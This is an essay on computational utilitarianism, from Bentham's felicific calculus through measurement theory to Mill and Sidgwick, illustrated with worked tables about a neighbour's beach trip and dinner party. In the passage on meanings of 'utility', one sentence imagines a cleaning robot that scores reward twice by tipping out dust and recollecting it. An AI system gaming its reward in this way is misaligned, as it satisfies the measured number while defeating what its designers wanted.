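# Computational utilitarianism from Bentham's felicific calculus to machine ethics

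## What it takes to calculate utility

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge acts by how much good they do, counting everyone's good equally. Its best-known early advocate was Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English philosopher and law reformer, who took the good to be pleasure and freedom from pain. Pleasures and pains vary in amount, so Bentham and many after him thought arithmetic could, in principle, settle moral questions. Economists, psychologists and, more recently, computer scientists have also tried to do the arithmetic.

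Hedonistic act utilitarianism is the version of the theory that lends itself most directly to calculation. It holds that an act is right if no available alternative yields a greater total of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone equally. "Hedonistic" means that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and "act" means that each act is judged by its own results, whatever rule it follows or breaks. Under Bentham's form of the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, the goodness of an outcome depends only on how intense its pleasures and pains are and how long they last. The same entry lists implications that few people accept, including that it is permissible to kill an innocent person whenever doing so makes the total slightly higher. These are objections to the principle, but even someone who fully accepts it could have no idea how to work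 out what it requires in a particular case.

People wanted a calculation because it promised public, impartial reasons in place of intuition. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham argued that judging acts by personal sentiment is "despotical" if one man's sentiment binds everybody, and produces as many standards as there are men if each man's sentiment binds only himself. In the second case, two people who disagree have nothing further to say to each other. Applied to crime, Bentham added, relying on sentiment means "punish as you hate". He thought that such feelings agree with utility more often than not, since people tend to hate what harms them, but that when they go wrong they are most likely to be too severe. A principle ought to point to some "external consideration" that can guide and correct the feeling. He conceded that nobody can prove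 the principle of utility itself, because a chain of proofs has to begin somewhere. The calculation therefore still starts from intuition, and it relies on intuition again if the person doing it makes up the numbers, so the source of the numbers matters a great deal.

### The instruction

As something to carry out, hedonistic act utilitarianism looks like this:

1. List the acts open to you.
2. List everyone whom any of those acts might affect.
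3. For each act, list the ways things could turn out, and give each a probability.
4. For each outcome and each person, write down a number for that person's pleasure minus pain.
5. Add up the numbers within each outcome, multiply by the outcome's probability, and add the results.
6. Choose the act with the largest total.

The total in step 5 is the act's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, V(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) × Σᵢ uᵢ(a,s), where p(s|a) is the probability of outcome s if you do act a, and uᵢ(a,s) is the pleasure minus pain of person i in that outcome.

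Suppose Ruth is planning a Saturday out with her neighbour Omar. They can go to the beach or to the cinema, and the forecast gives a 70% chance of a dry day. Ruth loves the beach. Omar mildly prefers the cinema and hates getting wet.

| Act and weather | Probability | Ruth | Omar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, dry | 0.7 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Beach, rain | 0.3 | −4 | −6 | −10 |
| Cinema | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

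The beach has an expected value of 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × (−10) = 6.8 and the cinema has 6, so they should go to the beach.

It may still rain, and then the cinema would have produced more pleasure. The definition of a right act concerns what the acts would actually bring about, while the six steps use only what Ruth can know on Saturday morning. Many philosophers keep both ideas and say that the beach was the right choice on her evidence even if the cinema would in fact have been better.

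Even this small case required six values, a probability, a list of acts and a list of people. With ten acts, a thousand people and five possible outcomes for each act, the table would need 50,000 values and 40 probabilities (four per act, since the fifth follows from the rest). No one derived the lists of acts and people, either. The first omits Ruth's option of staying at home, and the second omits the lifeguard and the family in the next row of the cinema, whose feelings also count.

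### Three problems

Three difficulties recur in attempts to fill in such a table.

The measurement problem is the difficulty of assigning meaningful numbers to pleasure, welfare or preference. The table gives Ruth a 10 for a dry beach and a 1 for the cinema, which raises the question of what she has ten times as much of at the beach. Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a teaching version of Bentham's method, identifies quantifying pleasure as the major obstacle. It suggests rating intensity from 0 to 10 for pleasure and from 0 to −10 for pain, which lets students assign a number but doesn't settle what the number means.

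The prediction problem is the difficulty of knowing what an act will cause, for whom and with what probability. Small errors can change the decision. If p is the chance of a dry day, the beach is worth 24p − 10, so it beats the cinema only when p is above two thirds. A forecast of 60% instead of 70% therefore changes Ruth and Omar's better choice from the beach to the cinema. The table also leaves out everything after Saturday. Omar might catch a chill, or meet someone on the beach and have children with her, and those children's pleasures and pains belong in the sum too. Lander University notes that a full calculation would have to cover everyone who will ever live, and that it "could only be vaguely estimated". For most acts, nobody has even a vague estimate of effects a century away, and in practice people stop calculating at some convenient date and hope that the remaining effects cancel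 out.

The commensuration problem is the difficulty of putting different kinds of good, or the goods of different people, on one scale. Ruth's day at the beach contains a swim, a sunburn and some gossip, and a single 10 has to represent all of it. Hedonism makes this easier by stipulating that there is only one kind of good. Bentham defined utility in terms of "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" and added in a parenthesis that they all came to the same thing. Different people's pleasures still have to be put on the same scale. Bentham considered a community a fictitious body whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it", so his whole account of the public good relies on adding one person's pleasure to another's.

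Solving the measurement problem for each person separately would not make that addition possible. Ruth and Omar might each own a perfect pleasure meter, but the two meters might use unrelated units. Why that would matter depends on what can be done with numbers on different kinds of scale.

### What temperature and length can teach

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether human sensation can be measured. The committee met for seven years without reaching agreement. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add sensations. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist whose loudness scale the committee had debated, concluded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that the disagreement was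 about the word "measurement". He proposed calling any assignment of numerals by rule a measurement, then asking which changes to the numerals would leave the scale as useful as before.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Someone who puts a hand into three basins of water can number them 1, 2 and 3 from coldest to hottest. The labels 1, 2 and 50 would work equally well because they keep the same order, so the size of the gap between two labels carries no information.

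An interval scale adds meaningful differences, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But water at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, because zero Celsius does not mark an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit, the same two readings are 140 and 86, and the first is no longer double the second. Any conversion of the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive, is allowed.

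A ratio scale has a real zero, so "twice as much" has meaning. Length is measured on a ratio scale. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, and this stays true in inches because the only change the scale allows is multiplication by a positive constant. Temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero, is also on a ratio scale, and in kelvins the 60-degree water is about 10% hotter than the 30-degree water.

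(Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, where numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts. Statisticians have long disputed how far his scheme should dictate the analysis of data, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, put the complaint in their title. The scheme still serves for asking what a sum of pleasures means.)

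Even with only Ruth to please, leaving Omar aside, the instruction needs more than a ranking of outcomes as soon as there is any risk. Ruth ranks the dry beach first, the cinema second and the wet beach last, at 10, 1 and −4. On those numbers the beach has an expected value of 5.8 for her, against 1 for the cinema. If her scale is only ordinal, 10, 9 and −4 represent her ranking equally well, but the cinema then wins by 9 to 5.8. An interval scale is enough. Doubling all her numbers and adding 30, as in the rough rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, still leaves the beach ahead, by 41.6 to 32.

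Building Ruth's numbers out of feelings also requires an intensity scale with a real zero, presumably at the point where an experience is neither pleasant nor painful. Lander University follows the usual method of multiplying a pleasure's intensity by its duration, but describes the intensity ratings as ordinal, and ordinal ratings can't be meaningfully multiplied. An interval scale isn't enough either. An hour at intensity 5 scores 5 and two hours at intensity 2 score 4, so the short, strong pleasure ranks higher. Adding 2 to every intensity, which an interval scale permits, changes the scores to 7 and 8 and reverses the ranking, though nobody's feelings have changed. Including the empty second hour in the short pleasure's score prevents the reversal, but someone then has to rate an hour of feeling nothing in particular, which amounts to locating the zero.

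The physicist Norman Campbell thought that sensations in general, pleasure included, could not be measured on a scale that demanding. We can lay planks end to end and heap weights in a pan, but we can't combine sensations in this way. Without such an operation, he argued, psychologists had established only an order. Stevens replied that a great deal of successful measurement doesn't involve combining things physically. His loudness scale used listeners' judgements of the ratio between two tones. Later theorists took a middle position. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that one can sometimes construct additive scales for two attributes by observing only their joint effect, for instance how a person's preference for a reward varies with its size and with the delay before it comes. Campbell's claim was therefore too sweeping, but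 whether pleasure has the structure these methods require must be checked case by case. Even if it does, a scale built from Ruth's judgements applies only to her.

### Adding one person's pleasure to another's

We can now bring Omar back into the example and suppose that he and Ruth each have a sound interval scale of their own. The unit of an interval scale is arbitrary, so we can multiply all of Omar's numbers by ten without misrepresenting his feelings. His dry beach becomes 40, his wet beach −60 and his cinema 50. The beach now totals 15.8 and the cinema 51, so the two of them should see the film. Any multiplier above 1.2 reverses the choice.

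Adding a constant to one person's utilities does not change which act ranks higher. If Omar gets 100 extra points in every outcome, the totals for both acts rise by 100 and the beach is still ahead by 0.8. This holds because Omar exists whichever act Ruth chooses. When an act determines whether somebody will exist, the position of the zero matters a great deal. A sum across people therefore needs at least comparable units of difference, so that it makes sense to say that Omar gains more from a change than Ruth loses by it.

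A judgement of that sort is an interpersonal comparison: a judgement that one person's gain in utility is larger or smaller than another's. It differs from a judgement about who is better off overall. The maximin principle, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, favours the worst-off, so it requires comparisons of people's levels of utility to identify them. Utilitarian addition requires comparisons of gains and losses instead. Until there is a common unit, "counting everyone equally" has no definite meaning, because giving each person's numbers a weight of one favours whoever happens to have the larger numbers.

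One possible fix is to rescale each person's scores so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. With the original figures, this gives the beach about 1.34 and the cinema about 1.36, so the cinema narrowly wins. But rescaling assumes that the distance from worst to best is the same for everybody, and in the original table it was 14 for Ruth and 11 for Omar. Removing that difference loses information if the original figures were meaningful. If they were not, the equal ranges are a convention, and someone who prefers the beach could propose a different one.

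Many economists and philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are meaningless, since nobody has access to another person's mind. Yet everyone makes them. A parent with one painkiller gives it to the child with the broken arm rather than the one with the grazed knee, and would be baffled to hear that the choice had no basis. A rough judgment is enough there because the difference in pain is large, but Ruth's table requires a ratio between her unit and Omar's that is accurate to within about 20%, which common sense rarely provides.

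### Four meanings of "utility"

People who agree on the arithmetic may still disagree about what they are adding up, because "utility" has changed its meaning several times. In ordinary English it means usefulness. Bentham narrowed this to a tendency in an object or an act to produce pleasure or prevent pain. In his sense, the cinema ticket has utility because it leads to Omar's enjoyment of the film, but the enjoyment itself does not have utility. Bentham came to regret the word. In a note of 1822 he wrote that "utility" does not point clearly enough to pleasure and pain, or to the number of people whose interests are at stake, and he preferred to speak of the greatest happiness.

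In *'Utility'*, Broome (1999) explains that the economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition, but economists after him began to use "utility" to mean the good an object produces rather than its tendency to produce good. For a hedonist that good is pleasure, so utility in this second sense is pleasure. The numbers in Ruth's table are utilities of this kind.

Economists and decision theorists later gave "utility" a third meaning, a number that represents preference. *Utility Theory* (1988) describes its field as the study of quantitative representations of people's preferences and choices. A higher number means only that the person prefers that option, for whatever reason. Suppose Ruth would enjoy the beach more but would rather take Omar to the cinema because he has had a bad week. In this sense, the cinema has more utility for her. Anyone who derives numbers from her choices and enters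 them in the table as amounts of pleasure will get the wrong total, and may also count Omar's enjoyment twice, once in his column and once in hers.

The fourth meaning comes from computing, where "utility" or "reward" can refer to the number that designers set a machine to maximize. They may write the rule for calculating it by hand or, in more recent systems, fit the rule to people's comparisons. A cleaning robot might earn one point for each gram of dust it collects. It can earn points without anyone feeling or preferring anything, and it could earn them twice for the same dust by tipping it out and collecting it again.

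## Bentham's calculus of pleasure and pain, 1776–1832

Moral arithmetic is older than Bentham. In the 1720s the philosopher Francis Hutcheson held that the best action is the one that brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number, and he put some of his ethics into algebra. He reasoned that the public good a person does equals their benevolence multiplied by their ability, so their benevolence equals the good divided by their ability. A poor man who feeds a family for a week therefore shows more benevolence than a rich man who does the same. But Hutcheson used the formula to judge people's characters, and he had no procedure for measuring the good that went into it.

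In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian law reformer Cesare Beccaria judged laws by the greatest happiness divided among the greatest number, and considered how a punishment's severity, duration, certainty and promptness each affect its power to deter.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), Bentham found the idea of utility in 1769 in Beccaria, David Hume and the French philosopher Helvétius, and did not know of Hutcheson's version. In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), he made the greatest happiness of the greatest number the measure of right and wrong. He explained how to calculate this happiness in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he had in print by 1780 and published in 1789 as groundwork for a penal code. Later writers named the procedure the felicific calculus, or calculation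 of happiness, a name Bentham himself did not use.

### Seven circumstances

Bentham wrote the chapter with legislators in mind. They work on people through pleasures and pains, so they need to know how much force each one has. For one person and one pleasure, taken alone, he named four circumstances that raise or lower its value:

- intensity, or how strong it is
- duration, or how long it lasts
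- certainty or uncertainty, or how likely it is to happen
- propinquity or remoteness, or how soon it will come

The same four apply to pains. Someone judging an act must also consider fecundity, the chance that a pleasure will lead to further pleasures or a pain to further pains, and purity, the chance that it will not lead to feelings of the opposite kind. Learning to swim is a fecund pleasure, and heavy drinking is an impure one. Bentham added that, strictly speaking, fecundity and purity are properties of the act and not of the feeling. For example, a headache after a fourth glass of wine counts against the act of drinking it but does not change the pleasure of its taste.

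The last circumstance is extent, the number of people affected.

Fecundity and purity refer only to later pleasures and pains. Raising a pleasure's value for its fecundity and also entering the later pleasures would therefore count them twice. Bentham's procedure avoids this by counting the later feelings only in their own entries.

### The six steps

In modern wording, the procedure for judging an act is as follows:

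1. Start with one of the people whom the act affects most directly, and value each pleasure it appears to produce for them at first.
2. Value each pain it appears to produce for them at first.
3. Value each pleasure that appears to come later.
4. Value each pain that appears to come later.
5. Add up the pleasures, add up the pains, and take the difference. This is the act's good or bad tendency for that person.
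6. Do the same for everyone else concerned. Add up the good balances, add up the bad ones, and take the difference. This is the act's tendency for the community.

Giving a dinner is one of Bentham's examples of an act made up of many smaller ones. Suppose Ruth, from the earlier example, gives a dinner on Sunday night for her friend Lena. Omar lives next door, and the walls are thin. The table multiplies intensity, on a scale from 0 to 10, by duration in hours and by probability. It omits propinquity because everything happens within a day or so.

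| Person | Step | Pleasure or pain | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | Dinner and company | 6 | 4 | 1 | +24 |
| Ruth | 2 | Washing up | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Ruth | 3 | Leftovers for lunch | 3 | 1 | 1 | +3 |
| Ruth | 4 | Hangover | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | −15 |
| Lena | 1 | Dinner and company | 5 | 4 | 1 | +20 |
| Lena | 4 | Missing the last bus | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
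| Omar | 2 | Lying awake | 4 | 3 | 1 | −12 |
| Omar | 4 | Tiredness at work | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | −12 |

Step 5 gives Ruth a balance of +10, Lena +18 and Omar −24. In step 6 the good balances total 28 and the bad one 24, so the dinner has a good tendency of 4. Omar suffers that night and more on Monday, but the procedure does not require anyone to compensate him.

(Bentham's labels sit a little awkwardly here. He counts a later pain as the impurity of the first pleasure and also as the fecundity of the first pain. Ruth's hangover is therefore an impurity of the dinner, which is sensible, and a fruit of the washing-up, which is not. The sum comes out the same.)

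Ruth could measure the hours in the table with a clock and estimate the probability of a hangover from her experience of previous Mondays, but the intensities are invented. Bentham's chapter gives no unit of intensity or method for finding one, yet the verdict depends on these figures. If Omar's sleeplessness rates a 6 instead of a 4, the bad total becomes 30 and Ruth ought to cancel. If the hangover rates a 7 instead of a 5, Ruth's balance falls to 4 and the dinner fails again, by 22 to 24. Few people could say with confidence whether a hangover was a 5 or a 7. Ruth also chooses the numbers herself, and she may favor the dinner because she has already bought the wine.

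The multiplication does not come from the chapter either. Bentham lists the circumstances that raise or lower a pleasure's value without explaining how to combine them. Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, reconstructs a rule from a much later work, the *Codification Proposal* of 1822:

value = intensity × duration × probability × e^(−rt)

Here t is the number of years until the pleasure or pain arrives, and r is a discount rate, which makes distant feelings count for less. Bentham illustrated remoteness with a 5% interest rate, at which a pleasure twenty years away keeps about 37% of its value. Gustafsson thinks Bentham meant the figure only as an illustration, since 5% had been the Bank of England's rate for over a century.

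People's own discount rates can be far more extreme. Lander University has students work out which sums of money at different dates they would find equally attractive, and one student was indifferent between $1 in a week and $12,000 in twenty years. If that student discounted feelings as steeply as money, almost nothing in middle age would matter to a decision made now. Bentham never fixed the rate, and Jeremy, a computer program from the 2000s named after him, simplified his calculus by using only some of the seven circumstances.

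### Acting and not acting

As Bentham words them, the six steps cover the pleasures and pains that an act produces, but not what would have happened otherwise. Several philosophers, including Anthony Quinton and Michael Slote, have therefore read Bentham as holding in the *Introduction* that an act is right if it produces more pleasure than pain, even if something better was available. Ruth's dinner passes that test because its pleasures exceed its pains by 4.

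Gustafsson argues that Bentham meant to compare doing an act with not doing it. Suppose that taking a medicine causes one unit of pain and going without it causes two. Neither produces any pleasure, so on the literal reading both are wrong. But Bentham held that to prohibit an act is to command its omission, and that nobody can command and prohibit the same thing, so taking the medicine and refusing it can't both be wrong. In *Deontology*, a posthumous work on private ethics, he also described applying the principle of utility as taking account of people's feelings both when the act is done and when it is not. And he wrote repeatedly that preventing a pain "comes to the same thing" as producing a pleasure. Gustafsson therefore counts averted pains among the pleasures in steps 1 and 3, and averted pleasures among the pains in steps 2 and 4.

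Counting forgone pleasure can change the answer. If Ruth would otherwise have spent those four hours reading a good novel, at intensity 2, she gives up 8 units of pleasure by going to the dinner. The total drops from 4 to −4, so she should stay in and read.

People usually have more than two courses of action, so comparing only two seems to fall short of producing the greatest happiness. Gustafsson replies with an example of three options worth 3, 2 and 1. Whoever takes the option worth 2 also omits the option worth 3, and that omission is wrong because the omitted act would have produced more happiness. Only someone who takes the best option does nothing wrong. Oddly, the theory makes the status of the middle option depend on what the person would do instead. It is right if they would otherwise take the option worth 1, and wrong if they would otherwise take the option worth 3. Gustafsson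 thinks this does no harm to the theory as a guide to action, because a person can always avoid wrongdoing by choosing the best option.

His reading adds words to Bentham's six steps, but it is still the more believable one. The chapter opens by naming "the avoidance of pains" as one of the legislator's ends, and a legislator who ignored averted pain would have to forbid painful dental treatment even when it prevents worse pain. This reading makes the calculation longer, since Ruth must now forecast the evening both with and without the dinner.

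### What Bentham expected of it

Bentham wanted people to keep his calculus in view, but he did not expect them to follow it strictly before every moral judgement or every legislative or judicial decision. He thought that the closer their reasoning came to it, the more exact that reasoning would be. For most everyday decisions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought it enough to know the general tendency of an act from past experience. Someone who knows that loud dinners tend to annoy the neighbours, for example, doesn't need to calculate the effects of each one.

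He also denied that he had invented anything. He claimed that people already reason this way whenever they have a clear view of their own interest, and he used the price of land as an example. An estate is valuable because of the pleasures it allows its owner to enjoy and the pains it allows him to avert. Everyone agrees that it is worth more if the owner will hold it for longer, is more certain to get it, or will get it sooner. Bentham added that the intensity of the pleasures "is never thought of", because it depends on how each owner uses the estate. Buyers leave out fecundity and purity for the same reason.

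This example supports Bentham less than he supposed. Buyers and sellers can agree on how long a pleasure will last, how soon it will come and how likely it is, because a calendar and some knowledge of the odds are enough to settle these. They don't have to agree on its intensity, which decided Ruth's dinner, because each buyer includes his own expected enjoyment in his bid. But a legislator estimating how much a month in prison hurts has no bids to look at.

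### A unit, or money instead

In a manuscript written before *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham proposed a unit of pleasure. He assigned the number one to the faintest pleasure a person can distinguish, and higher numbers to stronger pleasures. This defines the bottom of the scale but not how many of the faintest pleasures equal a given stronger one. Working that out requires a way of counting upwards from one, which the economist Francis Edgeworth tried to provide a century later with the just noticeable difference.

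Elsewhere, Bentham was less hopeful about measuring pleasure and pain. Quinn (2013), in *Bentham on Mensuration*, quotes notes on punishment in which Bentham remarked that pleasure and pain, unlike money, do not divide into parts that one can number. In a French essay on lotteries, he admitted that it is hard to equate a pleasure valuable mainly for its intensity with one valuable mainly for its duration. He was weighing the long pleasure of hoping for a prize against the brief pain of learning that one's ticket is a blank, and he could not persuade himself that the pain outweighs the hope, even for the most melancholy temperaments. He may well have been right about most ticket holders, but he reached that conclusion by comparing a very long feeling with a very short one, without measuring either. John Stuart Mill later made the difficulty worse by claiming that some pleasures are better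 in kind, whatever their amount.

If pleasures have no countable parts, perhaps something countable can represent them. In another manuscript that Quinn quotes, Bentham called money the "direct and proper measure" of the pleasure of receiving money and of the pain of losing it. He thought it was also an exact measure of pleasures and pains with other causes, and the only one possible. Ruth, for example, might be willing to pay up to £60 rather than cancel her dinner, and Omar up to £30 for a quiet night. These sums can go into a table without anyone having to rate the pleasures and pains themselves out of ten.

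Bentham knew that £30 might matter more to Omar than £60 does to Ruth, as it would if each pound mattered three times as much to him. He held that the richer of two people is probably the happier, but that each equal addition to a person's wealth adds less happiness than the one before, which economists now call diminishing marginal utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a given sum therefore does more good in the hands of a poor person than a rich one, and that money cannot be a direct measure of utility.

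Bentham had to set temperament aside to state this as a general rule. In a manuscript for his writings on civil law, he called each individual's peculiar sensibility inscrutable and said that nobody could form any general proposition without ignoring it. The rule therefore describes what to expect of people who differ only in wealth. It doesn't settle whether Omar is a miser or whether Ruth would hardly notice losing half of what she owns.

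His work on punishment has the same difficulty. *The Rationale of Punishment*, which reached English readers through a French edition by his translator Étienne Dumont, contains an exchange rate between fines and prison based on the offender's average daily earnings. For a labourer earning two shillings a day, ten days in prison would equal a fine of twenty shillings. The rate accounts for his lost wages but not for the experience of prison. Bentham warned that "the same nominal punishment is not the same real punishment", and observed that depriving a prisoner of writing materials matters little to most people but is a severe loss to a professional author. He accepted that money might not measure some injuries at all, such as damage to a person's honour.

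### Adding apples to pears

Step 6 adds Omar's balance to Ruth's and Lena's, and Bentham had doubts about that too. Binmore (2011) reports in *Jeremy Bentham* that Bentham likened adding different people's happiness to adding apples to pears. He called the assumption that this can be done a "fictitious postulatum", a fiction one has to grant before the argument can start. One man's happiness never becomes another's, even when the two are added. Bentham kept the assumption because he thought all political reasoning would stop without it.

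Bentham was willing to keep using ideas he called fictions. He thought some fictions were necessary to human speech, so long as people could explain them in terms of real things, and he considered pleasures and pains real. He defended this particular fiction by comparing it to the assumption of equal chances in the mathematics of probability. No actual die is perfectly fair, but people get useful results by calculating as if it were.

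The comparison is good up to a point. Anyone who suspects a die is unfair can roll it a thousand times to measure its bias, but no similar test would show how Omar's units compare with Ruth's. The fiction is easier to accept for a legislator dealing with thousands of strangers than for someone judging between two neighbours. If the legislator has no reason to think that people on one side of a question feel things more strongly than those on the other, the errors may roughly cancel across so many people, which they can't do between two.

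### Working method or checklist

Readers have long disagreed about how literally to take Bentham's calculus. In *Bentham's felicific calculus*, the economist Mitchell (1918) identified the method's assumptions: that the happiness of different people can be added, that numbers can represent intensity, and that money can serve as a common denominator for different kinds of pleasure. Bentham had expressed doubts about each. Mitchell concluded that in practice Bentham used the calculus to classify rather than to calculate. The French historian Élie Halévy took a similar view, and asked whether in Bentham "the taste for classification has got the better of the analytical spirit".

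Chapter IV of Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* contains no worked calculation, and the next chapter catalogues the kinds of pleasure and pain.

Quinn disagrees with the suggestion that the calculation was only for show. On his account, Bentham was committed to trying to measure the results of rules by the pleasures and pains they cause, and regarded giving up calculation as giving up rationality. In marginal notes, Bentham wrote "calculation, i.e. reason", and called anyone who discards it in favour of hostile passion an enemy to mankind. According to Quinn, Bentham knew that a legislator has only indirect access to other people's feelings, that those feelings depend on beliefs and attitudes people pick up from society, and that every inference about them may be mistaken. He still thought that reasoning from consequences was the only route to a rational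 morality.

Both sides can find support in Bentham's reasoning about crime. In the *Introduction* he told legislators to make up in severity whatever a punishment lacks in certainty. If a thief gains £10 from each theft and the authorities catch one theft in four, the fine has to exceed £40 to make stealing unprofitable. Legislators can calculate this because both the gain and the penalty are in pounds. If the penalty is a whipping, the circumstances serve as a checklist. The legislator can infer that a smaller chance of catching the thief calls for a harsher whipping, but he has to guess how much harsher.

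A checklist is enough when every circumstance favours the same side, or when one difference is very large, as Bentham thought it was with the lottery ticket. Only numbers could settle the case of Ruth's dinner, because the considerations conflict and the totals are close. The chapter suggests that Bentham wanted numbers in such cases, because step 6 refers to "the numbers expressive of the degrees of good tendency" that an act has for each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the procedure as a model of the ideal calculation, which fits both that phrase and his remark that people would seldom follow it strictly.

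Bentham understood what a proper measure would look like. In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), he remarked that a thermometer can show how much cooler it was at noon yesterday than today, but that a court has no comparable way to measure a witness's trustworthiness.

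## Mill's kinds of pleasure and Sidgwick's critique of calculation, 1861–1907

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), whose father had been one of Bentham's closest allies, denied that pleasures differ only in amount. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he noted that earlier utilitarians had ranked mental pleasures above bodily ones chiefly because they last longer, are safer and cost less. Bentham's calculus can include such advantages under duration, certainty and purity. Mill accepted them, but thought utilitarians could also hold that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable in themselves. He thought it absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when people consider quality as well in judging everything else.

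Mill would decide which of two pleasures is the better kind by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to, that one is more desirable. If they would keep it even if it came with a good deal of discontent, and would not exchange it for any quantity of the other that their nature is capable of, it is superior in quality. Mill expected these competent judges to choose the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings. He thought quantities could be compared only in the same way, since only people who have felt two pains can tell which is sharper, and only experience can show whether a given pleasure is worth a given pain.

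The test is a kind of election, and its results are only ordinal.

### What quality does to a sum

Suppose Ruth prefers an hour of poetry to any quantity of chocolate. If a bar of chocolate is worth 1 and the poetry 1,000, then 1,001 bars outweigh the poetry. Making the poetry worth a million only raises the number of bars needed. As long as both values are ordinary positive numbers and every bar adds the same amount, enough chocolate will always outweigh the poetry, so a single total cannot represent Ruth's preference.

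A pair of numbers can represent a higher pleasure that outweighs any amount of a lower one. The first number is the amount of higher pleasure, and the second, the amount of lower pleasure, matters only when the first numbers are tied. Poetry, at (1, 0), then beats a million chocolate bars, at (0, 1,000,000). But a one-in-a-million chance of the poetry has an expected value of (0.000001, 0), which also beats a million bars. Since almost anything a person does slightly alters their chances of some higher pleasure, chocolate would hardly ever affect a decision. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick drew much the same conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874, seventh edition 1907). If some pleasures did outweigh any amount of others, he wrote, a hedonist could simplify the calculation by treating the lesser ones as practically non-existent. He thought that ordinary prudence rests on the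 opposite assumption, that all pleasures and pains stand in some finite ratio.

One reply to Mill keeps a single scale of pleasure and treats higher quality as a very large quantity. His wording allows this, because the amount of lower pleasure his judges refuse is limited to what their nature is capable of. Someone who eats a bar of chocolate every day for eighty years eats about 29,000 bars. If an hour of poetry is worth 30,000 bars, it outweighs all that chocolate and can still be added to the same sum as other pleasures.

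That works for one person, but a utilitarian sum covers everybody, and 30,001 people with a bar each would outweigh Ruth's hour. Roger Crisp's *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* describes a case without the limit even for one life. A soul waiting to be born may have the life of the composer Haydn, who lived to 77, or that of an oyster, whose pleasure is very faint but whose life can last as long as the soul likes. If a year as Haydn is worth a million years as the oyster, the oyster's life is worth more once it lasts longer than 77 million years. Anyone who would still choose Haydn means something by quality that a large numerical weight doesn't capture.

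### Defining pleasure and finding its zero

Book II of *The Methods of Ethics* examines a person who seeks only their own greatest happiness, so its difficulties arise before anyone tries to add one person's pleasure to another's. This person imagines the series of feelings that each course of action would bring, then chooses the action whose series they judge preferable. Sidgwick was not much troubled by the complaint that this takes too long, because he thought a hedonist could ignore the less likely and less important contingencies, as a general does when planning a march.

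Sidgwick took more care over defining the pleasure to be measured. The evolutionary philosopher Herbert Spencer defined pleasure as a feeling that we seek to bring into consciousness and keep there, and the psychologist Alexander Bain identified pleasure and pain with the power to move the will. Either definition would let an observer measure a pleasure by how hard people work to prolong it. Sidgwick objected that how strongly a feeling moves people often doesn't match how pleasant or painful it is. People struggle to escape tickling although it is hardly painful, and exciting pleasures drive them harder than their pleasantness warrants. He also could not find a sensation common to all pleasures, as sweetness is to sweet things. He therefore defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable or, when comparing, as preferable. Shaver, in *Sidgwick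 on Pleasure*, defends this definition against recent objections and recommends it for normative work.

Under this definition, Ruth is the final judge of how pleasant her wine is while she is drinking it. The definition also rules out Mill's differences in quality, because if "more pleasant" means "preferable as a feeling", nobody can prefer the less pleasant of two feelings for its own sake. Someone who says that poetry gives less pleasure but a better kind must, on this view, value something other than the feeling itself, such as the knowledge it brings or the character it expresses, which may be a good reason to read poetry but isn't a hedonistic one.

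Adding pleasures and pains together requires a zero point. Sidgwick called it the hedonistic zero, a perfectly neutral feeling from which pleasures count upwards and pains downwards. He thought people often come close to this feeling and must pass through it, at least for a moment, whenever pleasure gradually turns to pain, though he did not insist that anyone ever has it. He rejected Epicurus's view that freedom from pain is the greatest pleasure. He also denied that ordinary life sits at zero, because in his experience a healthy person's routine activities are a frequent source of moderate pleasure. The position of the zero matters most when an act lengthens or shortens a life. An operation that gives a patient ten more uneventful years adds almost nothing to the total if uneventful hours are neutral, and a great deal if they are mildly pleasant.

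### Objections to measuring pleasure at all

The Oxford philosopher T. H. Green had argued that hedonism fails for reasons more basic than errors of measurement. He claimed that nobody can conceive of pleasure apart from its conditions, and that a "sum of pleasures" is meaningless because each pleasure is over before the next begins. Sidgwick had good answers to both claims. A spectator's thoughts at a tragedy are quite unlike those at a farce, but the spectator can still judge which will give more pleasure. Each hour is also over before the next begins, yet people add hours up. A hedonist wants as much pleasure as possible over a lifetime and doesn't expect to enjoy it all at once.

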